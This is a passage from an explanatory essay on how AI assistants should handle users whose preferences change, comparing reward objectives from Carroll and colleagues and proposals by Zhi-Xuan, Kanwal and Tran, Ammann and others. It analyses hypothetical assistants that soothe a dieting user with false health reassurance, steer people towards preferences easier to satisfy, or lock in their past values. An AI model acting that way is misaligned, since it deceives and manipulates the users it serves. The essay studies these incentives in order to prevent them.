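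| Myopic reward | Alice's at the present dinner only | Do nothing | Order |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Alice the developer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version of Alice | Do nothing | Refuse |

Real-time reward favours reassuring her because one bad score at the first dinner leads to nine good ones, for a total of 160 points instead of 100. Under initial reward, the assistant follows her first request, but it would do so even after a doctor told her she had recovered. The last five objectives are different attempts to avoid such results.

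**Natural-shift reward** judges each dinner by the preferences Alice would probably have had by then if the assistant had done nothing:

$$U_{\text{NS}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(x_t)$$

The table assumes that she would have stayed worried. If there was a 30% chance that she would have relaxed by herself, ordering would score 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 20 = −8, and doing nothing would score 4. Ordering becomes the better choice once that chance passes 50%. Unlike initial reward, this objective allows for changes people would have made without the assistant, but it gives the assistant no credit for helping them improve faster than they would have alone. It can also still favour pushing someone into a life he would hate, as it does with Derek, the reluctant poet, because he would have kept his ambition without an assistant.

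**Constrained real-time reward** uses Alice's scores at each dinner but allows only policies that leave her development unchanged:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The constraint forbids the assistant from changing Alice at all, so the assistant can't gain by changing her. This is very restrictive, since the model's states include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. For example, it would forbid the assistant from telling Alice, truthfully, that her blood pressure was back to normal, because she might relax.

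With a **myopic reward**, the assistant looks only one step ahead, which comes closest to doing what Alice says. It has no reason to influence her now so that she is easier to please at later dinners, but it also has no reason to avoid harming her later. If she would enjoy hearing tonight that one burger won't hurt, it would tell her so, even if this weakened her resolve by the weekend. Because it can't look ahead, it is also less useful for goals that take months, like a diet.

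**Privileged reward** uses one set of scores that the developer considers correct. These could be the scores Alice would give if she were better informed and free of bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a well-known version of this for humanity as a whole in 2004. But nobody can put Alice in that ideal state and ask her, so someone else has to decide what she would say.

Carroll and colleagues use the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, to show how hard this choice is. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of them, and wants them even for times when she is tired. The scores representing her preferences have the same structure as those of Bob, whose system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone.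 No rule based only on the scores can do both, so a developer needs some further reason to treat the cases differently. Even the nudge is debatable, because Diana may have a good reason for not wanting to be nudged.

**ParetoUD** requires influence to be acceptable to every version of the user. A policy $\pi$ is "unambiguously desirable" if each version expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

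$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the assistant must pick one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for the rest. Suppose the assistant could also order a bean burger, which worried Alice scores at 12 and relaxed Alice at 5. Both versions prefer this to inaction, so the assistant may order it every night, even if that leads Alice to like beans. But worried Alice would score nine bean burgers and one fast-food dinner at 88, compared with 100 for inaction, so the rule forbids this plan even though relaxed Alice would score it 165 points higher than inaction.

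*Constructive Alignment* criticises this rule for favouring inaction. Doing nothing always passes the first test, because it can't leave anyone worse off than doing nothing would. It can fail the second test, as it does when bean burgers are available, but real people's past and future selves may rarely agree as clearly as they do in that example.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. In their five examples, which include Bob, Derek and Diana, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never led to behaviour they marked as undesirable, and in most of the examples these two objectives had the system do nothing. In one exception, the system can get a man who drinks too little water to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD permits this, and the researchers found it hard to say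 whether it should.

These examples are small and invented, and the researchers judged them by their own moral views. They show that each objective can go wrong, but they don't prove that no better objective exists. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. But a developer can't expect to choose between the two Alices by using a formula.

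### What would she have wanted without the assistant?

Natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on the inaction baseline, which is hard to specify in practice. Fading seems to make it even harder to specify, though this is an inference from combining Carroll and colleagues' model with the philosophy of tools, and neither establishes it.

When someone has used an assistant every day for three years, nobody has observed how she would have developed without it. If she no longer notices the assistant, she may not remember which of her habits began with its suggestions. Switching it off now wouldn't show how she would have developed, because she would keep the preferences she had already learned and would also be coping with the loss of a familiar tool. "Doing nothing" is therefore a clear option only for an assistant she has never used, since losing the help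 of one she relies on would be a disruption.

Even if researchers could observe the baseline, other influences would have shaped it too. Without the assistant, Alice would still have seen advertisements for burgers and used delivery apps that list them first. On Verbeek's view, this Alice is no more authentic than the one with the assistant, so it is unclear why her preferences should take priority.

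Researchers can still use the baseline to measure how much an assistant changed Alice. But natural-shift reward also uses the baseline preferences as the standard the assistant should meet, and mediation theory gives us reason to doubt that step.

A company could use a **holdout group** to measure how the assistant changes people's preferences. It would randomly choose some new customers to wait a few months for the assistant, or give them a version that makes no suggestions. Comparing them with other new customers would give good evidence of the assistant's average effect, but wouldn't reveal what any particular person would have wanted without it. The average could also stay the same if the assistant made half its users more careful about food and half less careful.

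Small errors would also matter. Suppose that 45 of 100 people like Alice relaxed about their health without an assistant. The true share could plausibly be from 35% to 55%, and with the scores above, natural-shift reward switches from favoring refusing to favoring ordering at 50%. Holdout groups also become less informative over time, as their members use other companies' assistants or take advice from friends who do.

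**Records from before adoption** are more personal. If Alice kept a food diary before she had an assistant, it shows something about what she wanted then. But people's answers vary even when nothing has influenced them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The researchers repeated six of the choices within and across three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

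Some of these changes may have been improvements. Some participants seemed to simplify how they decided, while others varied more or less at random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a simplification only if it is legitimate, and should ignore random variation. This gives developers a reason to ask users about their preferences more than once. If 15 of a user's 100 recorded preferences differ after a year, but 10 would have differed a week later anyway, the year accounts for far fewer than 15 of the changes.

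An assistant that relied too heavily on old records could also hold people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this risk at Google DeepMind. In the model, a user's values $V$ move towards those that suit her circumstances, $E$, at a rate $w$. Her assistant's picture of her values, $M$, follows them at a rate $\lambda$, and the assistant pulls her back towards that picture with strength $\alpha$. The full model also includes her friends' influence and some random variation. Without those two, and with circumstances changing at a steady speed $v$, the equations settle at a constant lag:

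$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the user falls four times as far behind her circumstances as she would without an assistant. If the assistant updates its picture of her values faster, at $\lambda = 0.6$, she falls only 1.5 times as far behind. She may not notice, because in this model people keep using an assistant as long as its picture matches their current values. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

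The lag follows directly from the model's assumptions that the assistant pulls people only towards their past and that some set of values suits their circumstances best. The model therefore shows how value lock-in could happen, but real assistants may behave quite differently. An assistant that keeps proposing new things, like the one that added a cooking class to a quiet week in Portugal, pulls its user away from their past.

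**Comparing different assistants** doesn't require a group of people who don't use one. A company could randomly assign its regular users to two versions, then check whether the two groups want different things six months later. This is probably the most practical test for people who already depend on an assistant, but it can't detect an influence that both versions share. If both soothe Alice equally well, the comparison will show no difference.

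*Constructive Alignment* treats the choice of baseline as a judgement that depends on the setting. For an educational system, the right comparison may be a human tutor. By the same reasoning, we could compare Alice's assistant with a dietitian, who would influence her but would be unlikely to soothe her into eating burgers. This comparison is more useful than asking how she would have turned out in isolation, but someone has to decide that dietitians are the right standard.

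### Serving something other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the puzzle about which preferences to serve arises because preferences are the wrong target. In their view, an AI system should meet standards that suit its role, so a general assistant should try to be a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what its user wants, and help her make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It would respect the values behind her requests, let those values change without manipulating them, and consider other people too. Her preferences would still matter as evidence about her values and as information the assistant needs to do its job.

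They argue that developers already work this way to some extent. The people who compare answers for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one they would personally enjoy. A developer could likewise measure success by asking people whether an assistant's conduct meets agreed standards. The people affected would negotiate those standards, or developers would work out what those people would have agreed to.

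The ideal of a good assistant rules out the worst version of Alice's story, in which the assistant soothes her to raise her satisfaction, because that is manipulation. But it doesn't settle what the assistant should do when she asks for the burger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to respect a person's autonomy, which suggests ordering it. They also say her values can take priority over her immediate requests, which suggests reminding her of her health or even refusing. Raters would have to weigh these principles, and their own preferences could easily influence the result. Negotiation has risks too. Li warns that participatory methods depend on the available social infrastructure, so they could worsen existing inequalities.

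Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do accept preferences as a target for narrow tasks in which people can readily weigh one aim against another, such as grocery shopping, mathematics homework and travel planning. Narrow tasks aren't always safe, since the woman going to Portugal had her priorities change during a single planning session, but the damage was limited to one holiday.

For broader systems, they suggest removing the assistant's reason to prefer one instruction over another. An assistant that scores its success under every instruction on a single scale could gain by persuading Alice to ask for something easier. They propose a system that ranks outcomes within each series of instructions but not across different series. It would try to carry out whatever Alice asked but have no reason to steer her towards asking for burgers. This would address the incentive without anyone having to decide which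 version of Alice to serve. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system at scale, and it might still influence her by accident.

*Constructive Alignment* keeps changing preferences at the centre and tries to govern how they develop. Kanwal and Tran propose that an assistant should improve its user's well-being within five limits:

| Limit | What someone would have to measure | For Alice |
|---|---|---|
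| Inner coherence | How far her wants, goals, identity and values recommend different actions | Whether her meals conflict with her wish to be healthy |
| Reflective endorsement | How dissatisfied she is when she looks back | Whether she regrets giving up the diet |
| Bounded influence | How far and how fast her preferences depart from a chosen baseline | Whether the assistant relaxed her much more than a dietitian would have |
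| Epistemic integrity | Whether factual errors behind her preferences grow | Whether she now underestimates the risk to her health |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | How much control she keeps over her future when her preferences are unclear | Whether she can easily return to the diet |

Epistemic integrity is the most useful of these for Alice. If the assistant soothed her with false claims about her health, it did something wrong whichever version of her preferences we use. Epistemic integrity is also relatively easy to test, by checking her beliefs against medical evidence.

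Other limits bring the earlier difficulties back. Reflective endorsement asks Alice as she is at the end, so an assistant could satisfy it by making her content. Bounded influence is supposed to prevent this with a budget $B$ for the total distance $\Delta_t$ between her preferences and the baseline:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \leq B$$

But this sum keeps growing as long as a change lasts. A lasting shift of 0.1 uses up a budget of 10 after 100 steps, even if the shift is slight and she is glad of it. A developer could raise the budget or shorten the period, but would then be deciding how much an assistant may change someone.

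Kanwal and Tran say openly that the limits, the baseline and the ways of measuring them are normative choices, which is more honest than hiding those choices in a training objective. But the choices could still be paternalistic. Kanwal and Tran think an assistant may sometimes need to intervene against existing preferences, for example in cases of addiction. Their assistant is also meant to improve the user's objective flourishing as well as satisfy preferences, so the developer needs a view about what is good for the user.

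A third approach is to look at how a change of values comes about. In *1. Premise one* (2023), the first in a series of essays, Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable. She goes on to argue that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. In one of her examples, a man suspects there is something valuable in jazz and keeps going to concerts until he loves it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. Only the man directed the process and could have stopped it at any time.

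A developer applying this test would check whether the user chose the process, understood it and could still slow or reverse it. Fading matters here because a person can't correct a process she doesn't notice. The test is less paternalistic than judging the outcome, since Alice may come to prefer burgers as long as she gets there freely. But it still depends on her preferences, because we can't tell whether she directed a change without knowing what she wanted while it was happening.

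Ammann calls her account provisional, and her third case shows why. Someone with no interest in jazz becomes obsessed with it after a recommender keeps suggesting videos. Nobody forced them, but they didn't set out to change either. Ammann considers this neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Much of what assistants do is probably similar. The woman hadn't thought about cooking until a class appeared in her plan, though she could have deleted it at any time.

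### The case for preference targets

A defender of preference targets could reply that these alternatives all move authority away from the user. If Alice asks for a burger and the assistant refuses, she can at least object that it isn't doing what she wants. If it refuses because a burger would reduce her "coherence" or "flourishing", she has to dispute the company's theory of how her life should go. The company also has its own interests, and might conclude that spending more time with its assistant counts as legitimate growth.

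Users also know a good deal about their own preferences and can report them easily. Preferences differ from person to person, so serving them doesn't require everyone to agree on what makes a life go well. Economists have long used satisfied preferences as a stand-in for welfare, partly because this lets them avoid that question. Critics such as Li are right that people can be misinformed or adapt to bad circumstances, but it doesn't follow that a software company would judge better than they do.

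This is a good argument for giving users authority over what an assistant does, but a weaker one for training the assistant to maximise their satisfaction, because the assistant can then gain by changing the people who are supposed to be in charge. Developers who train on preferences also still have to make judgements. They must decide whether to score Alice's dinners by her opinion at the start, at each meal or at the end, and that choice can determine whether she gets the burger.

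The most defensible position keeps the user's authority and gives the assistant no reward for influencing how she uses it. This doesn't resolve the conflict between Alice's two requests, but she can help settle it herself. When she first asks the assistant to refuse unhealthy food, it could ask what it should do if she changes her mind. She might choose a reminder, a day's delay or a firm refusal. Her answer would be a preference about how to handle changes in her preferences, which Carroll and colleagues' model can't yet express directly. She could also set a date for reviewing the rule so that her earlier choice wouldn't bind her indefinitely.

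### What a developer could do now

If Alice never set such a rule, the assistant should probably remind her once of her earlier request and then order the burger. One meal usually matters little, and she can return to her diet tomorrow. A longer delay would make more sense for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as stopping a treatment or moving money out of a pension.

Developers could also have raters judge the result of a long conversation, not just the final reply. Raters would judge it twice, once against what the user asked for at the start and once against what she said she wanted at the end. If both judgements favour the same answer, developers can train on it. If they disagree, developers could leave the example out of training and have someone read the conversation. For the trip to Portugal, that person would see that the plan had changed from a quiet week by the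 sea to a cooking course, and could check whether the woman had chosen the change or drifted into it. This method borrows the idea behind ParetoUD without making the assistant inactive whenever two versions of a user disagree.

Such a check would miss changes that build up over months, because the user may already have changed before the conversation begins. To find these changes, a company could compare versions of its assistant over several months and include a small holdout group of new users who agree to wait before using it. The company should ask everyone the same questions twice before the trial begins.

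A company that sets limits on influence should publish them, along with the comparison it used and the names of the people who chose that comparison. Users could then object to a limit or change it for themselves. Alice might let an assistant change her taste in food without limit, provided it never tells her that her health is better than it is.
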